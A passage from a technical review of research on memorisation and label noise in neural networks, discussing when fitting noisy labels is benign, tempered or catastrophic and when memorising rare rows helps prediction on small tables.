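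These results show that the last layer contains a lot of redundancy, but they are weaker evidence that the redundancy is why the networks predict well. One reviewer pointed out that Olson and colleagues had not tested whether networks with less correlated sub-networks predict better. The same reviewer doubted the analogy with a forest, because a forest gives its trees equal votes, whereas the linear program uses the training data to choose the shares. In several experiments, Olson and colleagues also found no valid split for networks with few hidden layers. If these shallow networks can fit small tables exactly and still predict well, there must be another explanation.

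### Infinitely wide networks and later comparisons

Shallower networks did well on the same collection of tables. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used 90 UCI tables with up to 5,000 rows and a median of 583. They trained dense networks with one to five layers of 512 units for 2,000 epochs, and found that the networks could reach zero training loss in under 100 epochs. They also tested networks with infinitely wide layers.

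A network of infinite width is easier to analyse than a finite one. When gradient descent corrects the prediction for one row, it changes the weights, and this also changes the prediction for every other row. The size of that side effect depends on

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output and ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. This quantity is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a finite network it changes during training, but in the infinite limit it stays fixed. Training to the end on squared error, in very small steps, then gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which predicts a new row from a weighted sum of the training labels. A computer can calculate these predictions without training a network at all.

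| Classifier | Mean accuracy on 90 tables | Tables with at least 90% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | 81.95% | 88.9% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | 85.6% |
| Finite network, starting weights scaled as in the NTK | 81.02% | 85.6% |
| Finite network, standard starting weights | 80.88% | 81.1% |

The finite networks of Arora and colleagues came within 0.7 points of the forest, closer than the untuned ten-layer networks of Olson and colleagues. Arora and colleagues tuned the number of layers, the learning rate and whether to use batch normalisation. The tuning rows overlapped with the test rows, which probably raised all the scores a little.

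The NTK only narrowly beat the forest, winning on 42 tables and losing on 40. Arora and colleagues report a "mean difference" of 2.51%, but the mean accuracies differ by only 0.39 points, so the larger figure presumably ignores which method won. The NTK beat the standard finite network more clearly, by 50 tables to 27. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the NTK's predictions vary less, as they don't depend on random starting weights. This explanation fits the idea that reducing variance is what helps on small tables, and it doesn't require any sub-networks.

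However, the NTK's result is not clear evidence that exact fitting is harmless. Arora and colleagues used the kernel in a support vector machine, a classifier with an adjustable penalty for training errors, and tuned that penalty. When the penalty is low, the classifier can misclassify noisy training rows. The finite networks are better evidence.

Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021), in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*, varied the number of rows directly. They took 72 tables from the OpenML collection, capped each at 10,000 rows, and trained forests and dense networks with one to three hidden layers on eight subsets of each table. The smallest subsets had five times as many rows as classes. They conclude in the abstract that forests excel on small tables, but their detailed results are more mixed. Forests were more accurate than networks at the larger sizes, and average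 performance had little relation to sample size. The forests' probabilities were more reliable at small sizes and the networks' at larger ones.

Xu and colleagues chose each model's settings once, on the full table, and reused them for all the subsets. The networks also had a weight penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. But it gives no sign that the predictive performance of dense networks collapses as tables shrink.

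### What survives in the hidden layers

Even when a network predicts poorly, its hidden layers may hold the information needed to predict well. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, call this latent generalisation. They trained a dense network with four hidden layers on MNIST digits after replacing 80% of the labels with random ones. Its test accuracy was 34%. A simple classifier applied to the outputs of a later hidden layer scored over 80%, although it used the same corrupted labels.

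For each label, this classifier, or probe, finds the main directions in which the hidden outputs for all training images with that label vary. It then assigns a new image to the label whose directions best match the image's hidden outputs. Simpler probes, such as one that picks the label with the nearest average output, did about as well.

A likely reason is that the wrong labels cancel out over many images. Some of the random replacements happen to be right, so 28% of the images labelled "3" really are threes, compared with 8% for each other digit. As the largest group, the threes shift the average towards themselves. The network's output layer loses this advantage because it has to fit each label separately.

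The same researchers followed this ability through training in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026). In most of their networks, the probe's accuracy rose with the network's own, then fell less as memorisation set in. They also built a simpler probe with one direction per class. Because this probe is linear, they could replace the network's output weights with its directions. In many cases, this improved test accuracy without further training. The modified networks mostly stopped reproducing the wrong labels, but much of the accuracy gain was often lost when training on the corrupted labels resumed.

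Lounici and colleagues also got their largest improvement on tables by replacing the output weights with a formula, although they trained the hidden layers through the formula too. Refitting the last layer on a small table takes little compute, so it is easy to try.

The 80% figure needs care, though, because with 80% of labels replaced, the original probe scored higher on this network before training than after it. Random hidden layers already preserve enough of the image for the probe to work, so its score does not show that training taught the network about digits. The linear probe did better on the trained network, which is stronger evidence that it did. Early stopping kept the network above 90%, so the probe recovered only part of what continued training had lost. All of these experiments used images, and averaging away wrong labels will be harder with 600 rows than with 60,000.

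### Why accuracy can hold up when R² collapses

The plain networks of Lounici and colleagues had a negative average R² on three regression tables, whereas those of Olson and colleagues had scores close to those of random forests. Much of this difference could come from how performance was measured, since only the sign of the network's output matters in a two-class task, while its size also matters in regression.

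Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, worked out the difference exactly for a linear model with normally distributed columns, where one column determines the target. Let s be the fraction of the true signal that survives in the model's prediction. Let c be the standard deviation of the irrelevant variation that the other columns add, measured in standard deviations of the target. Leaving out noise in the test labels, their formulas give

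R² = 1 − (1 − s)² − c²

classification error = 1/2 − arctan(s/c)/π

Classification error depends only on the ratio of s to c, while a good R² requires s to be near 1 and c near 0:

| s | c | R² | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1 | −16 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.21 | 26.5% |

Muthukumar and colleagues also proved that this can happen to models that interpolate. In some settings with far more columns than rows, the interpolating model with the smallest weights approaches perfect classification as the table grows, while its regression error approaches that of predicting the mean. The model shrinks the signal almost to nothing but keeps its sign. Shrinkage alone cannot bring R² below 0, so the negative values on real tables must involve added variation or predictions that are too large.

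A few extreme predictions would be enough. Suppose the bank tests a network on 120 loans and one predicted loss is wrong by 20 standard deviations. That loan adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, whereas predicting the mean for every loan would give a sum of about 120. R² therefore falls by about 3.3. In classification, one bad prediction out of 120 can lower accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

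The measures may not explain the whole contrast. The smallest of the three regression tables left only 82 rows for training, far fewer than Olson and colleagues' median table had. Averaging ten plain networks also hardly helped on the regression tables, so averaging sub-networks probably could not have helped much either. Neither group ran a direct test, which would train the same network on the concrete table twice, once to predict the target and once to predict whether the target is above the median.

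## How the number of columns decides the cost of fitting noise

In the toy example of Olson and colleagues, fitting noisy labels cost a deep network about 1 percentage point of accuracy and a nearest-neighbour rule about 10. These costs might grow, shrink or stay the same as a table gains rows from the same source. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish three outcomes, described here for two equally common classes and for regression:

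| Outcome | Classification error as rows increase | Squared error in regression as rows increase |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible error | Approaches the variance of the noise |
| Tempered | Settles above the lowest possible error but below 50% | Settles at a higher, finite value |
| Catastrophic | Approaches 50%, the same as guessing | Grows without limit |

The definitions describe what the extra prediction error from fitting noise approaches as a table grows, but not how large it is at 600 rows.

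### The nearest-neighbour benchmark

Suppose a random share p of the bank's labels are flipped. The clean test error is the share of new loans for which a model's prediction differs from the correct label. As the table gains rows, a new loan's nearest neighbour becomes so similar to it that both almost always have the same correct label. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the neighbour's recorded label, which is then wrong for the new loan only if it was flipped, so the clean test error approaches p.

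If the labels of the new loans are noisy too, the error approaches 2p(1 − p), by the same calculation as in the toy example. With p = 10%, the rule's error is 10% on clean labels and 18% on noisy ones, compared with 0% and 10% for a perfect model. The rule is therefore tempered. Letting several neighbours vote reduces the clean error to 2.8% with three neighbours and 0.09% with nine, but the rule then no longer interpolates, because a loan's neighbours can outvote its own label.

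A model can nevertheless fit every label and avoid most of the cost. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five models on an artificial table of 4,096 rows, with one informative column and 16 uninformative ones. The noise made the lowest possible error 15%, and every model fitted 99.9% of the training labels:

| Model | Error above the minimum, in percentage points |
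|---|---|
| Lookup table with a majority vote | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Boosted trees | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single full-depth decision tree | 13.1 |

The lookup table returns the recorded label for any training row. For any other row, it takes a majority vote among the training rows with the same value in the informative column. The table contains every wrong label but almost never uses one on a new row. Nikolaou proves that all interpolating models store the same amount of label noise, here about 2,437 bits, and differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new rows. This comparison did not include a dense network.

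### Trained networks resemble the nearest-neighbour rule

Networks trained until they fit every label often lose about as much accuracy to noise as nearest-neighbour prediction does. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. An image network that fitted all these labels misclassified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, even though the labels never identified which animals were cats. If one of the bank's branches had recorded 30% of its repaid loans as defaults, a network might similarly misclassify about 30% of that branch's new repaid loans, and the average error over all branches could hide this.

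Mallinar and colleagues tested whether more training data would remove the harm from fitting noise. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the test error of an image network that fit its training labels perfectly levelled off as data was added, and it levelled off higher when more labels were flipped. A dense network trained to a perfect fit on two-class MNIST digits showed the same pattern, called tempered overfitting. After a single epoch, the same network was close to benign, meaning that the noise did little harm given enough data.

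They also used a far simpler task with ten columns, in which the rows were random points on a sphere and every row had the same correct label. A dense network that fitted the flipped labels still had a clean error almost proportional to p, even with hundreds of thousands of rows. In a regression version with five columns, test error came close to its minimum early in training. It began to rise once the training error fell below the variance of the noise, because after that the network could improve its fit only by learning noise.

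### One column: wrong labels control the gaps beside them

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, set out to explain the sphere experiment. They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which they call a two-layer network. The correct label yᵢ is +1 for every row, and they flip a share p of the training labels to −1. The network predicts +1 when its output N(x) is positive.

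Their theorems rely on an earlier result about training. Once a network classifies every row correctly, further training on a standard classification loss in tiny steps pushes its weights towards a solution of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training row i

where θ contains all the weights and biases. Training thus favours small weights among those that fit every label with some margin. It is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, which meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one.

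With a single column whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kornowski and colleagues prove that every stationary point satisfies

c·p⁵ ≤ expected clean test error ≤ C·√p

for some fixed constants c and C. The error therefore neither vanishes nor approaches 50% when p is small. However, the range is wide: with p = 10% and both constants set to 1, it runs from 0.001% to 32%.

The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring rows that all have wrong labels. Somewhere in each run, the network must predict −1 across the whole gap between two rows. A table of n rows has about np⁵ of these runs, and the gaps are about 1/n wide, so the total width of the wrong predictions is about p⁵, however many rows the table has. The upper bound holds because the labels change only about pn times along the line, which limits how complicated the network has to be.

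If training reaches a local minimum and not just a stationary point, the error is proportional to p. When a wrong label has a correct one on each side, the output at a local minimum runs in a straight line from −1 at the wrong row to +1 at each neighbouring row, so it crosses zero halfway. The network therefore predicts the wrong class across half of each gap beside the wrong row, as the nearest-neighbour rule would. Both theorems hold for networks of any width that can fit the data.

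### Many columns: new rows are almost perpendicular to old ones

Rows with many independent columns tend to be almost perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.26 in 15 dimensions and about 0.0007 in 2.3 million. A network can fit a row's wrong label by adjusting its output in the direction of that row, which hardly affects a new row that is almost perpendicular to it.

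The prediction for a new row then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every row. The network can fit the data with small weights by using its biases to predict +1 everywhere and making an exception for each of the pn wrong labels. With small biases, it would have to fit each of the (1 − p)n correct labels separately, which takes much larger weights when p is small. A network that fits the data with small weights therefore tends to predict new rows correctly.

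The theorem of Kornowski and colleagues guarantees a clean error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of columns d satisfies

d ≥ C·n²·log(n/ε)·log(n/δ)

The theorem also requires that p is below a fixed constant, that the table contains enough wrong labels that their share is close to p, and that the weights are near the smallest possible. A second version drops the condition on the weights but requires d to grow with the fourth power of both the number of rows and the number of hidden units.

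This argument works only if the network has biases. Without them, a network with two hidden units that fits even one −1 label has a clean error of at least 50%, which is catastrophic. One of its units must push the output down, so the output can be positive only where the other unit is active, which is half the sphere. A network of any fixed width without biases also keeps some error, however many rows or columns the data has.

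### What two million columns means for a real table

Researchers often shorten the condition on d to n² log n. For 600 rows, this is 360,000 × 6.4, or about 2.3 million columns. The full condition is stricter and requires about 37 million columns, if we set the unknown constant C to 1, the error to 1% and the probability to 95%. The bank's 15 columns would meet the shorter condition only if the table had at most three rows.

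The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary small tables. Fitting noise may still do little harm on them, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. In experiments with 500 and 2,000 rows, Kornowski and colleagues found that behaviour changed gradually from tempered to nearly benign as they added columns, starting with far fewer columns than the theorem requires. With 500 rows they tried 250, 2,000 and 10,000 columns, whereas n² log n is about 1.6 million. When almost half the labels were wrong, the clean error stayed well above zero even with the most columns.

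The theorem is also not a reason to add columns to reduce the harm from fitting noise. New columns would have to point in independent directions, so copies or combinations of existing ones would not help. The theorem assumes a constant correct label, which the network's biases can produce without using the columns. On a real table, extra uninformative columns can make it harder to learn from the useful ones.

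Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, study data that contains a signal to learn. The rows form two clusters, one for each class, and the networks use the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. They prove that if the clusters are far enough apart, the number of columns only needs to be proportional to the number of rows for overfitting to be benign. If the signal is no stronger than the variation in a typical uninformative column, the error is at least 12.5% even on clean labels. This requirement on columns is much closer to real data, such as a medical table with 100 patients and thousands of gene measurements, but a table with 600 rows and 15 columns still doesn't meet it.

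For tables with more rows than columns, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered in deep networks with weights of 0 or 1 and yes-or-no columns. The number of rows must be well above d² log d and well below 2^(d/2), which are roughly 4,400 and 33,000 for 30 columns. If the noise is independent of the columns, the error on noisy labels is close to 2p(1 − p), the nearest-neighbour figure. The theorem applies to the smallest network that fits the table, or to a random one that fits it, but not to networks trained by gradient descent.

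### Regression with a fixed number of columns

For regression, Mallinar and colleagues estimate how the cost of fitting noise depends on the number of columns. They use kernel regression as the equivalent of an infinitely wide network. For ReLU networks, their formula implies

squared error on new rows → (1 + 1/d) × noise variance

as the number of rows grows. Here d is the number of dimensions the data really occupy, which is smaller than the number of columns if some columns nearly determine others. Fitting the noise would double the minimum error with one dimension, but raise it by only 20% with five and 7% with 15. If the columns could explain 75% of the variation in the bank's losses, the best possible R² would be 0.75, and an interpolating network would reach about 0.70 with five dimensions or 0.73 with 15.

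The derivation uses approximations from physics, and 600 rows in 15 dimensions may be far from the limit. Still, it shows that fitting noise can add little prediction error even without millions of columns. Under the same formula, fitting noise is catastrophic for kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, which produces much smoother functions. The outcome therefore also depends on the shape of the fitted curve between rows.

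Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove that a cost remains for a broad class of smooth functions. They measure roughness with a Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order k. For any function that interpolates the table and is at most γ times as rough as the smoothest one that does, they show that

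expected error above the minimum ≥ C·γ^(−2d/(2k − d))

when the norm uses squared derivatives and k lies between d/2 and 3d/4. The constant C does not depend on the number of rows, so more data cannot remove the cost.

The reason is similar to the one-column case. A smooth function that passes through a noisy value can't return to the true values immediately, so it is wrong throughout a small region around that row. As the table gains rows, these regions shrink but become more numerous, and their total volume stays about the same. Rougher functions can return faster, so the bound falls as γ rises. With 15 columns and k = 10, doubling the permitted roughness makes the guaranteed harm 64 times smaller. Because C is unknown, the theorem shows only that the harm persists, and the harm may be slight.

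Modest, tempered harm from fitting noise cannot explain the negative R² that Lounici and colleagues found for plain networks on small regression tables. A theorem by Joshi and colleagues (2023), which Karhadkar and colleagues summarise, offers one possible explanation. When a one-column network fits noisy data with the smallest possible weights, the harm is tempered in average absolute error but catastrophic in average squared error. A few very large errors would produce this combination and also sharply lower R².

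### Interpolating with narrow spikes

Since the harm comes from functions that return to the truth too slowly, a function with very narrow spikes at the noisy rows should avoid it. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that this works for any fixed number of columns, even one or two. They start from ordinary kernel regression, where a kernel measures how similar two rows are, and add a second kernel that is 1 for a row compared with itself and almost 0 for any other pair. With this spike kernel multiplied by ρ, the prediction for a new row x is approximately

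f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹Y

where K contains the smooth similarities between training rows, k(x) those between x and each training row, and Y the labels. This is the formula for ridge regression with penalty ρ. The spikes make up the difference between the ridge prediction and the recorded label at each training row, then vanish almost immediately. If ρ shrinks slowly and the spikes narrow quickly as the table grows, the model fits every label and its error still approaches the minimum.

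Haas and colleagues built the same behaviour into a neural network by adding a rapid wave, about 0.014 high, to the ReLU. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden units on a two-column table of 15 noisy points from a circle. This network fitted all 15 points with nearly the lowest possible test error, while an ordinary ReLU network fitted them too smoothly and predicted badly. Removing the wave after training left a smooth curve close to the true one.

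This shows that having few columns does not in itself make interpolation harmful. But the useful part of the model is an ordinary regularised regression, and the spikes only bring the training error down to zero. Haas and colleagues find that the error approaches its minimum at the same rate with or without the spikes, so adding them has no benefit on a small table. Standard ReLU networks don't have these spikes. For infinitely wide ones, Haas and colleagues prove that lasting harm to prediction begins even before a perfect fit, once the training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction.

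A smooth model without spikes can also interpolate benignly in some physical problems. *Benign overfitting in Fixed Dimension via Physics-Informed Learning with Smooth Inductive Bias* (Wong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover an unknown function from noisy measurements of a differential operator applied to it. Working back from the measurements to the function damps rapid fluctuations, including much of the noise. Most tables record a noisy target directly, so they do not benefit from this damping.

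### Double descent and the size of the network

The width of the network, which has hardly mattered so far, matters most when the model has barely enough parameters to fit every row. This point is called the interpolation threshold. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the threshold, and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named this pattern double descent.

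Linear regression with independent, normally distributed columns shows why the peak occurs. Each column adds one parameter. With d columns and n rows, the noise adds d/(n − d − 1) times its own variance to the expected test error when d is well below n. Once d exceeds n, many sets of weights fit the table exactly, and the smallest of them adds n/(d − n − 1) times the noise variance. For 600 rows this gives:

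| Columns | Added error, in noise variances | Average share of the signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03 | 100% |
| 300 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 590 | 66 | 100% |
| 610 | 67 | 98% |
| 1,200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

With about 600 columns, there is hardly any choice in how to fit the noise, and the model often needs huge weights. With 60,000 columns, it can fit the noise using many small weights, so the noise does almost no harm. But the model also shrinks the signal almost to nothing, as in the result of Muthukumar and colleagues, so its regression predictions are useless.

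Widening a network adds parameters but not columns, so it doesn't necessarily have this drawback. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent in networks trained on modular arithmetic with wrong labels, across several activation functions, optimisers and noise levels. Larger networks predicted better even after fitting all the wrong labels. In the sphere experiments of Kornowski and colleagues, however, networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units had almost the same clean error. Earlier research reviewed in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found that more label noise raises the double-descent peak in test error.

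Very wide networks can also do worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), test loss on images rose again at large widths when there was enough noise relative to the number of examples, so medium-sized networks did best. In some cases this happened with only 20% of labels wrong. More data weakened this "final ascent", while stronger regularisation made it more pronounced by helping medium-sized networks most. The paper's theory covers only a linear network trained on data with far more rows than columns, which can't interpolate noisy labels.

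Their pattern resembles the drop in R² that Lounici and colleagues saw on their two smaller tables at the largest width. That drop was small enough to be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a medium width on a small, noisy table instead of assuming that wider is better.

Validation rows are a weak guide to that choice when they are few and their labels are noisy. Nikolaou proposes training two copies of each candidate on separate halves of the table and choosing the candidate whose copies disagree least about new rows, which need no labels. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the gap between this method's choice and the best available one was 60% smaller than with a single validation split. The method also matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. It can fail badly with models that are too simple, since two copies that always predict repayment never disagree.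 It is also unreliable when one class has more wrong labels than the other, and in regression it works well only if the candidates have similar systematic errors.

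## Rare but correct rows that are worth memorising

Memorising a correct label can improve a network's predictions for new rows, because the same kind of row may turn up again. Memorising a wrong label can at best leave those predictions unchanged. Feldman proved that when a population contains many rare kinds of case, a learner that fails to fit the rows it has seen only once makes more errors than it needs to.

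### The long-tail theorem

Feldman's model divides the population into subgroups, such as patients with a particular combination of conditions, and all members of a subgroup have the same correct label. The learner doesn't know how common any subgroup is. Feldman draws the subgroup frequencies at random from a list, rescales them to add up to 1, and draws the labels separately, so you can't infer how common a subgroup is from its label. The population has a long tail if rare subgroups together make up a substantial part of it.

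In a table of n rows, some subgroups will appear exactly once. Call these rows single rows. If every label is correct, then

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of single rows the learner gets wrong

The expected error is the share of new rows the learner gets wrong, averaged over possible populations and tables. The lowest possible error is that of the best learner with the same table. It is usually above zero, because some new rows come from subgroups the table doesn't contain. The last quantity counts mistakes on the training rows themselves, and τ₁ is the cost of each one:

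τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once in n rows is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appear exactly once.

The proof adds up the learner's errors over all subgroups, weighting each error by its subgroup's frequency. A subgroup seen once has an expected frequency of τ₁ whatever its label, so getting it wrong adds τ₁ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for subgroups that appear two or more times.

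Feldman's main example uses Zipf's law, under which the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 training rows and 50,000 subgroups, about 17% of the rows are the only one from their subgroup. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds 0.47/n to its error on new rows, where n is the number of training rows. The same formula for 600 rows and 600 subgroups gives about 130 such rows, and each one the learner gets wrong adds 0.58/n. If there are two classes and the learner guesses on these rows, it gets about 65 of them wrong, which puts its error on new rows about 6 percentage points above the minimum of 11%.

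The gain from memorisation comes from subgroups with a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of rows in the table. These are rare enough to appear only once in the table but common enough to appear again in new data. Suppose half the population belongs to 300 subgroups with a frequency of 1/600 each, and the other half to 180,000 subgroups with a frequency of 1/360,000 each. In a table of 600 rows, about 410 will be the only row from their subgroup, and about 110 of those will come from the more common subgroups. Memorising those 110 lowers the error from 43% to 34%, while memorising the other 300 barely lowers it. The training data doesn't show which rows are which, so the model has to memorise all 410 to get the benefit.

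Classical bounds on the generalisation gap are no guide to how much to memorise. They have to hold even if every row is a useless outlier, so anyone who relied on them would fit none of the rare rows.

### The value of one memorised patient

Suppose a hospital has a table of 600 patients that records whether a treatment worked, and only one patient has a metabolic disorder. If that rate holds, about ten of the next 6,000 patients will have it. Let r be the chance that a network trained without that patient's row predicts the right outcome for patients with the disorder, and p the chance that the recorded outcome is wrong. A network that memorises the row predicts the recorded outcome for all ten.

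If the record is right, memorising it gains 10(1 − r) correct predictions on average. If the record is wrong, memorising it loses 10r. Provided that recording errors are unrelated to what the network would have predicted, the expected change is

10[(1 − p)(1 − r) − pr] = 10(1 − r − p)

Memorising a record improves prediction when p, the probability that the record is wrong, is below 1 − r, the probability that the network would be wrong without it.

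| Accuracy on these patients without the row | Gain if the record is right | Loss if the record is wrong | Noise rate at which memorising stops paying | Expected change with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 50% | +4 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 20% | +1 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% | −0.5 |

The break-even point depends on the noise rate for patients like this one, which may be well above the table's average. Feldman notes that in most benchmark datasets the wrong labels are mainly on atypical examples. How common the disorder is only scales the gain and the loss, so it doesn't change the break-even point.

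Feldman's theorem for noisy labels multiplies τ₁ by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose r is 80%, p is 10%, and the recorded label contradicts the network's prediction. The recorded label is then right with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69%, so the margin is 0.38. The margin should count as zero when the alternative is more likely than the recorded label, but the printed formula has a minimum where it should have a maximum.

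Memorising one patient helps only if it changes the prediction for others with the same disorder, an effect Feldman calls coupling. A nearest-neighbour rule has coupling if the subgroups are well separated. For linear classifiers, Feldman proves it in an example where the number of columns grows roughly as the square of the number of rows, or about 360,000 columns for 600 rows, ignoring logarithmic factors. The narrow spikes of Haas and colleagues have almost no coupling, so memorising this patient with them would be harmless but useless. A network that memorises with wide patches could also change the predictions for patients without the disorder, a harm that Feldman's model leaves out because it treats subgroups as separate.

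### Why regularisation suppresses both

A wrong label on a single row looks just like a correct label on a rare row. In both cases the label differs from what you would predict from the other rows, and the network needs a similar change in its weights to fit it. Weight decay penalises that change equally whether the label is right or wrong.

An experiment in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) shows that one method of finding wrong labels can fail in rare subgroups. The method trains a network on half of the data, continues training on only the other half, and records how soon the network forgets each example from the first half. On artificial data, the network quickly forgot wrong labels in common subgroups. It forgot wrong labels in rare subgroups about as slowly as correct labels on rare examples, because the second half contained almost no examples that contradicted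 them.

Held-out rows can in principle help identify which rows are worth memorising. Usynin and colleagues count a memorised example as useful if it improves the prediction for at least one test example. But if the hospital holds out 120 patients, there is only an 18% chance that any of them has a disorder that affects 1 in 600. Validation can show whether more or less regularisation works better on average, but it usually can't show which individual rows should be memorised.

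Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise research that treats mislabelled rows and atypical but correct rows as the same. They argue that wrong labels need correcting or suppressing, whereas atypical examples need better features or more data like them. In a table of 600 rows, someone could check each suspicious row against its original record, which provides information that no training method can extract from the table.

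Limiting memorisation raises error more when data is scarce. Feldman considers ten classes, 5,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a learner whose memorisation score never exceeds 0.5. With 50,000 rows, the limit adds 1.5 percentage points to a minimum error of 1.8%. With 10,000 rows, it adds 3.5 points to a minimum of 11.3%. If one table combined these two populations, the same limit would raise error for the smaller one by more than twice as much as for the larger one.

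Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) found similar results with medical data in *Chasing Your Long Tails*. They trained models to classify X-rays and predict deaths from time series, using differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a model. The private models were much less accurate, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions.

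### Combining memorised features

Memorising a row can also help a model predict cases that don't resemble any training row as a whole. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study linear regression where each row has only a few non-zero columns and some columns are non-zero in just one training row.

Suppose a rare gene variant adds 4 days to a hospital stay and a rare drug reaction adds 6, and the table has one patient with each. The model learns the effects of the common columns from other patients. It then attributes the rest of each rare patient's stay to the gene or drug column, so its estimates are 4 and 6 days, each plus that patient's noise. For a new patient with both conditions, it adds the two estimates. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error from these columns is 2σ². A model that left out both columns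 would have a squared error of 10² = 100.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Patient | Squared error if memorised | Squared error if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Gene variant only | 9 | 16 |
| 3 days | Both conditions | 18 | 100 |
| 5 days | Gene variant only | 25 | 16 |
| 5 days | Both conditions | 50 | 100 |

With the larger noise, memorising makes predictions worse for patients who have only the gene variant. It still helps those who have both, because the two effects have the same sign while the two noise terms are independent.

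Zhou and colleagues prove that t of these rare features in a new row add an error of order σ²t, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires far more columns than rows. It also requires that rare features seldom occur together in training, because the model can't divide one remainder between two of them. In simulations with 1,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the error on rare features was roughly proportional to the noise, and it rose when rare features were more common. These simulated tables are more like a hospital table with a yes-or-no column for every diagnosis code than one with 15 columns.

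Zhou and colleagues then trained image networks to add up the values of three handwritten symbols. Most were ordinary digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, each with an assigned value and only one appearance in training. Every test example contained two of these ten images, a combination the networks had never seen:

| How the network combines the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
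|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay raised the average training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05. The damage barely shows in this average because the ten images are among tens of thousands of examples. However, the test reused these training images, so the networks had to recombine memorised images but never had to recognise a new drawing of a rare character.

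The last network in the table also fitted its training data, but it couldn't combine what it had memorised. A dense network also mixes its columns from the first layer, so it may not gain the benefit of combining what it memorises either. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a dense network on tabular data.

### Evidence from images and text, but not from tables

If the long-tail theory is right, a memorised example should mainly help with a few test examples of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of these test images were paired with just one training image.

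Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar subjects from different sets of photographs. MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has more examples, had only 35 pairs.

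Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested how removing memorised training examples affects accuracy on text. One of their datasets has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, about as many examples as a small table has rows. Removing the 30% with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. The most memorised negative sentences were unusual in that 36% of their phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative sentences generally. But the network had already been trained on other text, unlike a dense network that starts from random weights.

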